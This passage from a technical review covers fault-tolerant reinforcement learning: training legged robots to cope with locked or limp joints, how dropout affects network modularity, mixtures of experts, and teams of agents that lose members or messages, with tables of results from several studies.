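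The policy then ran on a real A1 without further training and survived the full 20 seconds with a locked hip, thigh or calf joint. The ordinary policy also survived with a locked hip, but lasted only 20% of the time with a locked thigh and 5% with a locked calf. Software imitated these locks by limiting the commands. With a 3D-printed brace on the calf instead, the ordinary policy lasted 35% of the time, so the two kinds of lock were not equally hard. Liu and colleagues do not give the number of trials.

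The results show that the complete recipe works, but they do not separate the effect of training with faults from the effect of knowing which joint had failed, because the ordinary student had neither. Liu and colleagues also trained a teacher without the joint's number, and they credit that information with limiting the loss of reward, but they did not train a matching student for the robot.

### Random joint masking

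Kim, Shin and Kim (2024), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion with Impaired Joints Using Random Joint Masking*, measured each part of their method separately. They trained a policy with PPO for the Unitree Go1, another small four-legged robot, and set the torque and action of one joint to zero.

A joint status estimator infers the failure from the last 30 observations. During training, a teacher receives the impaired joint's number and the properties of the ground, and the estimator learns to reproduce the teacher's internal summary. The policy receives this implicit description of the robot's condition rather than an explicit failure flag. A curriculum starts with an intact robot and adds failures of the knee, then the hip joint that swings the leg forwards, then the hip joint that moves it sideways. Kim and colleagues chose this order because failures nearer the body disturbed the other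 legs more.

The table gives the error in following a commanded speed of 1 metre per second in simulation. A robot that stood still would have an error of 1. The averages and worst cases cover the three joints of the front-left leg and the three of the rear-right leg.

| Condition | Ordinary policy | Masking | Masking and estimator | Masking, estimator and curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
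| Limp joint, average | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Locked joint, average | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Worst single fault | 1.03 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.27 |

Random masking accounted for most of the improvement for limp joints but very little for locked ones. With a locked joint in the front-left leg, masking alone raised the average error from 0.26 to 0.55. One likely reason is that masking sets a joint's torque to zero, so the policy had practised with limp joints rather than locked ones. The estimator halved the average error for locked joints, and the curriculum mainly helped the intact robot and the worst cases. The table gives only one figure per condition, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary if Kim and colleagues trained the policies again.

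Kim and colleagues' pseudocode stores the action after masking sets it to zero, but PPO needs the probability of the action the policy originally chose. Their policy also observes its recent actions, so an exact zero could accidentally signal a failure. It is safer to apply the fault inside the simulator and store the original command.

On an intact real Go1, the complete policy walked at 1.35 metres per second. It averaged 1.18 with one limp joint and 1.05 with one locked joint. The locked joint slowed the robot more even though it could still support the body, perhaps because a stiff leg gets in the way of the others. The robot also covered half a kilometre outdoors on hard ground, grass and pebbles with impaired joints.

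### Estimating the health of each joint

Zhang and colleagues describe the robot by a vector of health values between 0 and 1, one per joint, because a label of healthy or failed would not show how much a weak joint can still do. Their estimator, HealthNet, predicts this vector from the last ten steps, and the policy receives the estimate with its usual observations. The simulator provides the true values during training, so HealthNet is trained by supervised learning alongside the policy.

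They compared this policy with an ordinary one and with one that was trained on the same faults, with the same training budget, but had no health estimate. The table shows six of their 11 simulated tasks. Walker and Cassie are the two-legged robots from the sensor tests, and the last two rows give success rates for a robot arm.

| Task with weakened joints | Ordinary policy | Trained with faults | Trained with faults and health estimates |
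|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 633 | 642 | 776 |
| Walker, running backwards | 184 | 239 | 318 |
| Go2, flat ground | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 |
| Cassie, flat ground | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
| Stacking cubes | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |
| Opening a drawer | 59.6% | 64.8% | 72.6% |

Training with random faults alone accounted for between 5% and 41% of the total gain on the eight walking and running tasks, and it slightly reduced success at stacking cubes. This is the clearest evidence that random faults in training are not enough.

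It is less clear that the gain comes from diagnosis. Only HealthNet receives the last ten steps, so the comparison policy lacks both the health estimate and the memory. Testing a policy with the same ten steps but no health training would separate their effects. Zhang and colleagues' closest test replaced the vector with a single number for the robot's overall health and kept 82% of the full method's performance. Knowing which joint is weak therefore seems to help beyond knowing that the robot is damaged, although the paper does not name the tasks behind that figure.

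The type of fault tested may also exaggerate the value of a health estimate. If a joint moves half as far as commanded, a policy that receives an estimate of the joint's health can double the command, provided the software accepts the larger value. A larger command does not help a motor that has reached a reduced torque limit, so the estimate might bring a smaller gain with motors that have lost strength. All these tests took place in simulation, with three training runs per method.

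### Memory and gait timing on a heavy robot

Gravina and colleagues worked with Kyon, a 68-kilogram four-legged robot. A light robot can often avoid falling by taking quick steps, but a heavy one has less spare torque and cannot step as fast. They therefore had the policy set its stepping frequency as well as its joint angles. A reward encourages the feet to follow the resulting rhythm but excludes the foot of a damaged leg, so the policy can learn how to use that leg.

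Each training episode weakens one random joint at a random time. At first, the weakened joint keeps 25% of its torque. The simulator lowers this by 1.25 percentage points whenever the robot follows its commands well enough, until the joint is limp. The critic receives the fault mask and compresses it, with other simulator data, into 32 numbers. The policy learns to reproduce these numbers from its recent observations.

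Removing either this extra learning target or the past observations lowered the reward over five training runs per version. Most of the benefit of memory came from adding one earlier observation to the current one, and longer histories helped little. Gravina and colleagues conclude that a change over one step is enough to infer the hidden information. Besides faults, that information includes joint velocities, which the policy does not observe directly but can infer from two successive joint angles. Knowing the velocities would also help an intact robot, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain comes from detecting the fault.

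The evidence for adaptive timing is narrower. Gravina and colleagues compared their policy with one that had no set rhythm, on flat ground with one front knee limp. Both policies switched to walking on three legs. The adaptive policy stepped more regularly, with smaller joint accelerations, and raised its stepping frequency when only one leg supported the body. The rhythm-free policy was trained with a different reward for lifting its feet, which may explain part of the gap. The real Kyon also kept walking on flat ground after a rear knee lost power, but Gravina and colleagues do not report a success rate.

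None of their comparison policies trained without faults, so they do not measure what random failures contributed on their own.

### A network built around the body

You et al. tested whether a network's structure can help a policy compensate without a fault detector. An ordinary network receives all the Go1's readings as one list. Their structured network has a node for each of the 12 joints, 16 links between joints, and five larger units, one for each leg and one for the body. These parts exchange information several times before the network chooses a movement for each joint. The larger units let a signal about one joint reach the rest of its leg as a group.

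Faults affected two motors at a time. Training used 44 of the 66 possible pairs, and the tests used the other 22. In 30% of training episodes both motors were healthy, in 50% each had between 5% and 20% of its normal torque limit, and in 20% both were dead. The networks had similar numbers of parameters, and the table gives their returns averaged over three training runs.

| Network | Trained intact, tested intact | Trained intact, tested with faults | Trained with faults, tested with faults | Trained with faults, tested intact |
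|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.9 | 16.9 | 20.0 | 24.9 |
| Joints and links | 32.3 | 15.3 | 18.6 | 24.9 |
| Joints, links, legs and body | 32.6 | 15.6 | 22.4 | 27.2 |

The structured network did slightly worse than the ordinary one when trained without random failures but better when trained with them, completing 94% of episodes without a fall, compared with 88% for the ordinary network. Structure therefore added to the benefit of training with failures but could not replace that training. Links between joints were not enough on their own, since the network without leg and body units did worse than the ordinary one.

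### What the intact robot loses

None of these experiments shows that training with joint failures improves an intact robot's performance. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, the complete method increased the intact robot's speed error by 16%, and masking alone increased it by 42%. In You and colleagues' tests, training with faults lowered the intact robot's return by 27% for the ordinary network and 17% for the network with leg and body units.

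In You and colleagues' tests, intact robots never fell after fault training, but they followed commands badly. The training raised the ordinary network's velocity error on these robots from 0.05 to 0.31. It also raised the error with damaged motors, even though the robots fell less often. These policies seem to have learned a cautious gait for every condition. They received neither a failure flag nor a history of observations, so they had little information about when a normal gait was safe. They also trained with weak or dead motors in 70% of episodes, and longer training might reduce the loss of accuracy.

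Liu and colleagues report almost no difference between their ordinary and fault-trained policies before a joint locked. The ordinary policy moved at 0.55 metres per second and the fault-trained one at 0.57, slightly further from the target of 0.5.

Ordinary dropout reduces overfitting to a limited set of examples, but a simulator can generate new episodes indefinitely, so that benefit may be small here. Training with joint failures could still teach a robot to recover from stumbles when it is intact. These studies do not test this, which would require pushing intact robots trained with and without faults for the same number of training steps and comparing how often they fall.

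### The worst joint and several failures at once

The joint whose failure is most disruptive differs between robots, so a designer cannot reuse one robot's list of critical joints for another. Kim and colleagues found that limp joints near the body caused the most disturbance and limp knees the least. Gravina and colleagues found knee faults hardest to handle on the much heavier Kyon, because a limp hip often left the leg useful for balance, while a limp knee often forced the robot onto three legs.

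Training can also change which joint is worst. Judging by the earliest falls in Liu and colleagues' tests, the ordinary policy was most vulnerable to a locked calf and the fault-trained policy to a locked thigh. Kim and colleagues' results allow the most direct comparison between the worst fault and the average. Across the 12 faults tested on the real Go1, the robot kept 83% of its intact speed on average and 72% in the worst case, a locked sideways hip joint in the front-left leg. Performance was fairly even across these faults, but the tests covered only two of the robot's four legs.

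There is less evidence on several failures at once. Kim et al., Liu et al. and Gravina et al. all trained with one failed joint at a time. Liu et al. report that their robot could still walk with several joints locked, but give no figures. You et al. tested only pairs of failures, so they cannot compare two failures with one. The hardest test in *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) disables both hind legs, and the robot has to drag its body.

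Zhang and colleagues varied the number of impaired joints from one to eight. With six to eight impaired, Cassie's return was 3.9 with the ordinary policy and 40.5 with the policy that used health estimates. The reported gain of 928% is large mainly because the ordinary policy scored close to zero. It is more useful to compare 40.5 with the health-aware policy's average over all the Cassie tests, about 45, which suggests that return declines gradually as more joints are impaired. But many of those joints kept some of their movement and all of their strength, so this does not mean that Cassie can walk with eight dead motors.

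Zhang and colleagues' policy beat the ordinary one in 94% of the conditions tested on Go2 but only 84% on Cassie. The average gain therefore includes some combinations in which the policy was no better, and they do not report the worst one. *FT-WBC* (2026) explains that a failed leg motor on a legged robot with an arm can limit the arm's reach as well as the robot's walking, because the robot moves its body to extend the arm's range.

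### Removing an arm for good

*How to Better Train VLAs* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the REAL-I challenge, in which teams trained two-armed humanoid robots from a fixed set of demonstrations. For tasks that needed only one arm, two of the three teams that described their methods permanently masked the other arm, removing its readings from the policy's input and its movements from the output.

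The unused arm hardly moved in the demonstrations, so if something nudged it, the policy received an unfamiliar input and could move the working arm wrongly. In one team's simulations, small disturbances of the unused arm eventually destabilised the whole policy and sometimes made the robot collapse. Errors in the policy's output could also make the unused arm drift slowly into the workspace or shift a camera's view.

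Random masking would probably not have solved this. It would have taught the policy to work without the arm's readings, but whenever the readings were present, they would still have shown the same position. Removing the readings permanently ensures that the policy does not rely on them at all, but this is suitable only when the task never needs the arm. Random masking prepares a policy to lose a component it normally uses.

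The evidence for permanent removal is informal, because Wang and colleagues give no success rates for the same policy with and without the unused arm. The winning team removed it and scored 34.3 out of 50 in the final, while the runner-up, which does not mention doing so, scored 33.0. The policies also learned by imitation, whereas a reinforcement learning policy would move both arms while exploring and see the unused one in many positions, so it might be less easily disturbed. It could also learn to use the spare arm for balance, in which case removing the arm would hurt performance.

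## Modularity: redundant parts and specialised parts

A robot can do without an arm if the task never needs it or if something else can do the arm's job. Component dropout trains for the second case by rewarding redundancy, which means that several parts can do the same job. Modular design usually aims at specialisation, in which each part does a job that no other part does, so that engineers can inspect, test or replace the parts separately. Two groups of researchers found that dropout made image classifiers more modular. Both had expected it to make them less modular, as one would, because a fully specialised part has no stand-in.

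### Two ways to measure modularity

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, measure modularity from a network's weights. They treat each neuron as a point in a graph. The link between two neurons in neighbouring layers is as strong as the absolute value of the weight between them. A clustering algorithm divides the neurons into clusters $X_1,\dots,X_k$, and the normalised cut, or n-cut, measures how well the clusters separate:

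$$\text{n-cut}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}.$$

Here $W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ is the total strength of the links from cluster $X_i$ to the rest of the network, and $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ is the sum, over the neurons in $X_i$, of the strength of each neuron's links. Each fraction is the share of a cluster's link strength that comes from links leaving it, so a low n-cut means high modularity.

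Suppose two inputs feed two hidden units, and each input has a weight of 4 to its own hidden unit and 1 to the other. Each neuron's link weights then add up to 5. If each input forms a cluster with its own hidden unit, the total for each cluster is 10, of which 2 comes from links to the other cluster. The n-cut is 2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4. It would be 1 if all four weights were equal, and 0 without the cross-links.

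Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, start from what the units do. They score how similar each pair of hidden units in a layer is, then look for the grouping that best keeps similar units together. The score of a grouping is

$$Q=\sum_c\bigl(e_c-a_c^2\bigr),$$

where $e_c$ is the share of the layer's total pairwise similarity that lies between members of cluster $c$. To get $a_c$, each unit receives half the similarity of every pair it belongs to, and $a_c$ is the share of the total that the cluster's members receive. The square $a_c^2$ is the value that $e_c$ would have by chance. The modularity score $Q^*$ is the highest $Q$ that any grouping achieves. For four hidden units that form two pairs, it works out as follows.

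| Similarity within each pair | Similarity between the pairs | $Q^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.21 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Four units score zero if they all differ equally from one another, as four specialists might. With two pairs of units, making the units within each pair identical raises the score from 0.17 to 0.21, even though the pairs are no further apart than before.

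### Dropout made the classifiers more modular

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* replaced an earlier paper, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which explains why the result was unexpected. If dropout makes each neuron rely on many earlier neurons, it should make the whole network more interconnected. The experiments used classifiers with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, ten trained with dropout and ten without for each image dataset. The final stage of training deleted up to 90% of the weights, and the algorithm then looked for four clusters.

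| Training images | n-cut, no dropout | n-cut, dropout | Training accuracy, no dropout | Training accuracy, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2.00 | 1.84 | 100% | 97% |
| Clothing | 1.88 | 1.73 | 98% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 2.06 | 1.84 | 65% | 43% |
| Random noise with random labels | 1.88 | 2.04 | 100% | 11% |

Dropout slightly lowered the n-cut for all three sets of real images. Dividing the n-cut by four gives the average share of a cluster's connection strength that leads outside it, and for the digits this fell from 50% to 46%. The paper calls the trained networks "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

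Some of this clustering could come from a few large weights that happen to lie close together. To allow for that, the researchers shuffled each network's weights within their layers 320 times. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, only one of the ten ordinary networks had a lower n-cut than all its shuffled versions, compared with nine of the ten dropout networks.

The bottom row of the table is the exception. The networks without dropout memorised the random labels of all 3,000 images and became clearly modular. Dropout prevented memorisation, and the networks trained with it were barely more modular than their shuffled versions. The clusters therefore seem to develop as a network learns its task, and dropout cannot produce them if it stops the learning. A policy that fails to learn because its drop rate is too high would probably not become modular either.

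The effect also depends on the type of network. Filan and colleagues found it again in plain networks with 12 clusters instead of four. But VGG networks, which are larger and designed for images, were generally no more modular than their shuffled versions unless training combined dropout with deleting weights.

Lange and colleagues trained 270 small digit classifiers with different kinds of regularisation, including dropout at rates from 5% to 70%, and kept the 249 that learned the task. Dropout raised $Q^*$ more than penalties on the size of the weights did, especially in the first hidden layer, although they had predicted that it would lower $Q^*$ by spreading each function over many units. The number of clusters hardly changed, so the rise came from a sharper contrast between clusters. They conclude that dropout made the units within each cluster behave like near-copies, so that when one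 is missing, another can supply similar information.

### Why a high score need not mean separate jobs

This resolves the puzzle, because the networks became more modular by becoming more redundant. Lange and colleagues therefore say that the rise in $Q^*$ has little to do with the ordinary meaning of a module. For example, a layer might contain five clusters of nearly identical units and still need all five clusters to recognise any digit.

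The clusters also depend on the measure of similarity. An upstream measure compares what two units respond to, while a downstream measure compares how they affect the output. Suppose two hidden units in a walking policy both respond to the angle of the left knee, but one drives the left hip and the other drives the right. They are similar upstream but different downstream, so neither can replace the other. Lange and colleagues found little agreement between upstream and downstream clusters, and dropout raised the upstream scores most clearly. The near-copies may therefore receive the same information without being fully interchangeable.

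Lange and colleagues suggest that redundancy may also explain the lower n-cut of networks trained with dropout. But copying units does not lower the n-cut by itself. If each hidden unit in the small example above gets an exact duplicate, the links between and within clusters both double, and the n-cut stays at 0.4. To lower it, the copies would have to replace units that previously linked the clusters.

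Filan and colleagues also tested whether separate tasks produce separate clusters. They squeezed two digits side by side into one image. In one version the digits were the same and the network had to name them. In the other the digits differed and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, which should favour processing the two halves separately. The networks that learned to add were more modular relative to shuffled versions, but their n-cuts were not lower in absolute terms. Separate tasks do seem to affect the structure of the weights, but the raw n-cut is a poor way to detect the effect.

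### Four experts, two of them unnecessary

Designers can also build modules into a policy from the start, for example with a mixture of experts. The routers described earlier pick a few experts for each token. SoftMoE, the soft version, instead gives every expert weighted averages of all the tokens, then takes a weighted average of the experts' outputs. In a policy that plays Atari games, each token is a list of numbers describing one region of the screen.

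In *Don't Flatten, Tokenize! Unlocking the Key to SoftMoE's Efficacy in Deep RL*, Sokar, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2024) trained such policies on 20 Atari games with Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. In one experiment they removed two of the four experts during training, either both at once or gradually, and the scores did not change.

The experts might have learned overlapping functions, which would give the policy spare capacity if it lost one of them. Or the games might never have needed several experts, and the extra ones added nothing. The other experiments favour the second explanation. A single expert with a hidden layer four times as wide scored about as well as four experts. Sokar and colleagues also removed the limit on how many inputs each expert can process, which should have affected the scores if the limit had pushed the experts to specialise, but the scores barely changed.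 They attribute most of SoftMoE's benefit to keeping the regions of the screen as separate tokens instead of flattening them into one long list.

But experts without a speciality are not necessarily good backups for one another. The policies kept training after two experts were removed, so the remaining two could learn whatever the others had been doing. Experts in a finished policy cannot adapt in this way. One could instead switch off each of the six possible pairs of experts in a finished policy. If the experts were near-copies, the policy would still work with any pair missing. If the policy relied mostly on one expert, it would fail for the three pairs that include that expert.

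To test component dropout itself, researchers could train two policies, one with random experts switched off for whole episodes and one without, and then remove experts from both after training. The outcome can't be inferred from the pruning result.

### What a router does to its experts

When a router picks experts for each token, some experts may get almost no training. An expert that starts slightly ahead receives more tokens, improves faster and then receives still more, while others may receive none. Sokar and colleagues compared this with a scheme in which each expert selects a fixed number of tokens, so every expert receives some. The second scheme scored higher, and the gap grew with the number of experts.

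Soft routing has a milder form of the problem. The gradient that reaches an expert is proportional to the weight on its output, so an expert with a weight of 0.01 learns very slowly. Such an expert is useless as a backup because it hasn't been trained to do the job. Expert dropout should help. At a drop rate of 0.2, the router's first choice would be dropped and its second choice kept in 16% of episodes, and the second choice would learn from those episodes.

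In *Mixture of Experts in a Mixture of RL settings*, Willi, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train one policy on three simplified Atari games. When they rewarded the router for using the experts more evenly, the experts became less specialised but performance hardly changed. A designer therefore cannot tell from the intact policy's score whether its experts are specialists or could replace one another.

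The router's weights must also change when an expert disappears. In the soft version described by Willi and colleagues, the weight on expert $j$'s output comes from its score $s_j$ through a softmax, which makes all the weights positive and their sum 1. With one output per expert, removing expert $r$ and recomputing the softmax gives

$$c_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}},\qquad c'_j=\frac{c_j}{1-c_r}.$$

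For example, suppose three experts have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first one fails.

| | Copies, each with output 10 | Specialists, with outputs 10, 2 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| All experts present | 10 | 7.4 |
| First expert missing, old weights | 3 | 0.4 |
| First expert missing, new weights | 10 | 1.3 |

If the output weights are not recomputed after a failure, even perfect copies produce only 30% of the correct output. Recomputing them fixes this for copies but helps little with specialists, because it only amplifies the outputs of experts that have different functions. The weights that mix tokens into an expert's inputs need no correction, since the router computes them separately for each input. Expert dropout should also recompute the output weights during training, so that the policy is trained with the same rule it will use after a real failure.

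Willi and colleagues also tried a fixed router that gives each game its own expert, in effect a separate network per game. When the games came one after another in long blocks, this design performed best and retained what it had learned. When the order was changed so that Breakout came after Asterix, every other method's performance on Breakout collapsed. They did not remove experts from the fixed design in those comparisons, but removing the Breakout expert would predictably leave the policy unable to play Breakout, with its play on the other two games unchanged.

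### One sub-agent for each bodily need

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, divided an agent by its goals. The agent's grid world has four resources, each of which raises one internal level, as food or water would. All four levels fall steadily, so the agent has to move around to keep each one near 5.

The ordinary agent was a single Q-network, which estimates how good each action is, and it received one reward for all four needs. The modular agent had four Q-networks with about the same total number of weights. Each saw the same inputs but received a reward for only one need. The agent added up the four networks' estimates for each action and took the action with the highest total. The modular agent learned well with almost no random exploration, probably because actions that served one need exposed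 the other networks to new situations.

Halfway through training, Dulberg and colleagues fixed one level at 20, a value that neither agent had encountered. The modular agent kept the other three levels steady, but in the ordinary agent they became unstable and did not clearly recover. Each result is an average over 50 agents.

Part of this advantage may come from the reward formula. The ordinary agent's reward at each step is the fall in

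$$D=\sqrt{\sum_i |h_i^*-h_i|^4},$$

where $h_i$ is a level and $h_i^*$ is its target. When every other level is on target, correcting a deviation of 1 lowers $D$ by 1. With one level stuck 15 above its target, the same correction lowers $D$ from 225.002 to 225, a reward of only 0.002. The stuck level almost erases the ordinary agent's reward for looking after its other needs. The modular agent still earns 1, because each sub-agent calculates $D$ from its own level alone. A single network that received the sum of the four separate rewards would show how much of the advantage comes from having separate networks.

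Dulberg and colleagues never removed a sub-agent. The stuck level is fairly close to a removal because it leaves one sub-agent with no reward to earn, but that sub-agent's estimates still affect which action is chosen. If the sub-agent for water failed completely, the other three would still choose sensible actions for their own needs, and the agent would drink only when it happened to pass water on the way to something else. The damage would be limited to that one need, but no other sub-agent would take over the failed one's role.

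### Noise between modules

*MeMo* (2024) uses noise injection, a technique related to dropout, to divide work between the modules of a robot controller. A boss network sends a signal to a module for each leg or body segment, and each module also receives readings from its own joints. An ordinary network first learns the task with PPO. The boss and the modules then learn to imitate that network while Gaussian noise disturbs the boss's signal.

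If a module followed every detail of the signal, the noise would spoil its movements, so the module has to coordinate its joints largely by itself and respond only to a few broad features of the signal. Measurements on a six-legged robot confirmed this. Modules trained without noise responded about equally to most directions of change in the signal, while those trained with noise responded strongly to only a few.

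Gaussian noise adds a random amount to a signal, whereas dropout multiplies the signal by zero or by $1/q$. Suppose the boss sends a single number $b$ and the module outputs $wb$. Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ adds an expected squared error of $\sigma^2w^2$, and dropout adds $\frac{1-q}{q}w^2b^2$. If the boss's signal becomes ten times larger and the module's weight ten times smaller, the output and the error from dropout stay the same, but the error from Gaussian noise falls by a factor of 100. A network could therefore reduce the error from Gaussian noise by sending stronger signals, but it can reduce the error from dropout only by depending less on any one signal. Gaussian noise also never trains a module to work with no signal.

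The modules were useful on new bodies. Averaged over three runs, a 12-legged robot with leg modules from the six-legged one learned about twice as fast as with the best alternative method. But when the researchers added the noise during reinforcement learning instead of imitation, the modules did not speed up later training, even when the experience was collected without noise, as in the selective noise injection described earlier. MeMo therefore supports training a policy with reinforcement learning first, then dividing it into modules by imitation. Its transfer experiments do not measure how a robot copes when the boss or a leg module fails.

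### Damaging and disabling modules

Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026), in *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, damaged groups of neurons that had formed during reinforcement learning. They used SAC to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk, turn on the spot and hop in a repeating cycle, then grouped the neurons that tended to be active together. The largest group changed less than the others when the robot switched behaviours, and they interpret this group as a minimal "self" that represents the robot's body.

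To test how much the persistent group matters, they reset up to 40 neurons per layer to random values, either in that group or in the rest of the network, and then trained the robot on its next behaviour. Damage to the persistent group did slightly more harm, with a median difference of 0.6% over 504 matched pairs of runs. The difference had the same direction in 91% of random resamples of the pairs, which is suggestive but not strong evidence.

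The resets hit equal numbers of neurons in the persistent group and the rest of the network, but different shares of each. Judging by the typical group sizes, they hit about half of the persistent group in the first layer and nearly all of it in the second, compared with about two-thirds and well under half of the other neurons. If neurons within a group can replace one another, losing nearly the whole group should do more harm than losing part of it, whatever the group represents. The groups also come from an upstream measure, which Lange and colleagues found to be a poor guide to what units do downstream. Because training continued after the damage, the experiment measures how well a policy relearns, whereas a robot that loses neurons mid-task needs to cope immediately.

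EMERGE-Policy, a robot system by Fang, Yu and colleagues (2026), has a language model that plans a task and calls on separate modules to perceive the scene, move the arm, predict outcomes and check the result. It uses existing policies and does no reinforcement learning, so it is relevant to the design of modules but not to the effect of masking. On LIBERO-Plus, it succeeded 93.9% of the time with its prediction module and 88.3% without it. But the two versions also used different policies to move the arm, so the gap does not isolate the effect of removing the prediction module.

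The same system also shows how a fault in one module can affect another. A real robot stacked paper cups with a success rate of 94%, which fell to 85% when Fang and colleagues changed the camera angles and used fewer cameras. They attribute the drop to the change's effect on the tools that locate the cups and calculate where to put them. If those tools supply the wrong position, the robot can fail even though the module that moves its arm works correctly. This explanation is plausible, but the changed condition had only 30 trials, so chance could account for the drop.

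### When modularity contains damage

Whether a modular policy survives a loss depends on how the units for each job are divided among the groups that fail together. Suppose a policy has 12 units and three jobs. Each job has four units that can do it, and it continues as long as one of them works. The designer could build three modules, each with all four units for one job, or four modules, each with one unit for every job.

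| What fails | One module per job | Every job in every module |
|---|---|---|
| Any one unit | All three jobs continue | All three jobs continue |
| Four random units | All three continue in 99.4% of cases | All three continue in 99.4% of cases |
| One whole module | Two jobs continue | All three jobs continue |
| Two whole modules | One job continues | All three jobs continue |

A test must remove a whole module to distinguish a policy with redundant parts from one with specialised parts. Ordinary dropout on hidden units would train both to tolerate losing single units at random, so both would look robust in a test that removes units that way.

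Giving each job its own module limits the damage from losing a module if each job is useful by itself. After such a loss, the policy with one expert per game can still play two of its three games, and the agent with one sub-agent per need can still meet three of its four needs. If the task requires every job at once, the same design makes every module essential. A walking robot gains little from a working balance module if the module that swings its legs is missing.

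Putting every job in every module protects against missing modules, but it can make wrong signals more harmful. A module that sends false values disturbs all three jobs, and the rest of the policy has to detect and ignore those values. With one module per job, the same fault reaches the other jobs only through the weak links between modules. The redundant design would also be less modular as measured by n-cut if the copies of each job needed strong links across modules to work together.

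This is another reason to match the masks to the groups of components that fail together. Masking single units encourages copies of a function but does not influence which module holds them, so they may all end up in the same module. Masking whole modules rewards a policy for keeping a copy in another module, provided that the other modules have enough capacity and receive the inputs they need.

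## Teams that lose agents or messages

One can treat a team of robots as a single policy whose components are its members. $J(S)$ is then the return the team earns when only the agents in $S$ take part, and each agent has an average marginal contribution, just as a sensor does. The comparison is imperfect because an agent does more than a sensor. When a drone crashes, the team loses that drone's view of the ground, its ability to act, and any reward that only it could earn. If only the radio breaks, the team loses the drone's messages, but the drone may still do its share of the work.

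Losing an agent also complicates learning, because its actions may lead to rewards after it has gone. Lamenza, Olivieri de Souza and Endler (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting*, trained drones to collect data from sensors on the ground. When a drone fails, their algorithm counts its last reward and nothing after that. If a drone could either earn 5 points before crashing or drop a beacon that later earns the survivors 20, it would learn to take the 5. MA-POCA, an algorithm from 2021, instead credits an agent's earlier decisions with rewards that the team earns after the agent has gone. Lamenza and colleagues found no sign that this difference mattered in their task, perhaps because a drone is rewarded as soon as it reaches a sensor.

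### Dropping whole messages

Kim, Cho and Sung (2019), in *Message-Dropout*, used dropout with agents that send one another everything they observe. Each agent has its own Q-network, which takes the agent's observation and all its teammates' messages as input. Each extra teammate makes this input longer and learning slower. Kim, Cho and Sung mainly wanted to speed up learning, but dropout also helped the agents tolerate lost messages.

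1. The agents act with every message present and store their experience.
2. For each stored example in an update, the algorithm draws one mask value per teammate. With probability $p$ it replaces that teammate's whole message with zeros, both at the current step and at the next one. It never masks the agent's own observation.
3. When an agent chooses an action, it uses all the messages but multiplies the weights on them by $1-p$.

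The paper's text uses $p$ for the drop rate, but its formula draws a mask value of 1, which keeps the component, with probability $p$. To match the text, the formula would need to use $1-p$ instead.

Q-learning can learn from actions that another policy chose, so drawing the mask at the update does not cause the mismatch that disrupts PPO. But the agents never act without messages during training, so their stored experience contains none of the situations that follow from a lost message.

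In one test of message-dropout, six or eight pursuers had to surround two evaders on a grid. Higher drop rates made learning faster, most clearly with eight pursuers. After training, drop rates of about 0.2 to 0.3 gave the most captures. With eight pursuers, agents that received every message without dropout did worse than agents that never communicated, because their large input made learning too hard. Dropping single numbers worked less well than dropping whole messages. When message-dropout was also applied to the agent's own observation, learning was slower than with no dropout.

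Kim and colleagues also used the method in the critics of MADDPG, an actor-critic algorithm in which each agent acts on its own observation but each critic sees all the observations and actions. This improved learning too, but it cannot protect against lost messages, because the trained agents send none.

In the test of unreliable communication, pursuers trained with working links and then lost either half of the links or all of them. With half broken, agents trained with message-dropout caught more evaders than either agents trained without dropout or agents trained without communication. With all the links broken, they still did better than agents trained without dropout, but agents trained without communication did best. Training rarely drops every message at once. With five teammates, all five messages are missing in 3% of examples at a drop rate of 0.5 and in 0.03% at 0.2.

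The scaling rule may also have hurt performance with broken links. At a drop rate of 0.5, surviving messages keep their full weight during training, so messages have half their full influence on average. If half the links fail and the agent still halves its weights, their average influence falls to a quarter. An agent that knew which links were down could give full weight to the messages that arrived.

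*UC-PSRO* (2026) trained simulated swarms while gradually dropping more of their messages. In testing, the swarms' success rate rose as more messages were lost, which means they had not learned to use messages well. The paper suggests that training pushed each agent away from close coordination and towards heading decisively for the objective, and it proposes checking this by measuring how close together the agents arrive.

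In *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026), the policies were trained without dropped messages. In testing, four robots received no messages during a chosen share of time steps. Success declined smoothly as that share grew, until performance broke down at around 95%. The paper attributes this to the robots replanning as they go, which lets them use new information whenever a message gets through. Replanning should work for intermittent losses, but not for a radio that fails permanently, because no later message would get through.

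### Planning for departures before they happen

Message-dropout trains a team with missing inputs. In *Model-Free Learning and Optimal Policy Design in Multi-Agent MDPs*, Fiscko, Kar and Sinopoli (2024) try to solve a harder problem, in which the operator cannot switch off working agents for training. A central planner sends each agent $n$ a signal $\alpha_n$. Later, each agent independently stays with a known probability $\beta_n$ or leaves for good. The planner wants the policy with the best expected value after these departures, but can collect data only from the full team. With $N$ agents, there are $2^N$ possible teams.

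The problem becomes manageable under these main assumptions:

- Given the team's current state, each agent's next state depends on its own signal and not on the signals to other agents.
- The total reward is a sum of separate rewards $r_n(x_n,\alpha_n)$, each of which depends only on one agent's state $x_n$ and signal. An agent that leaves earns nothing.
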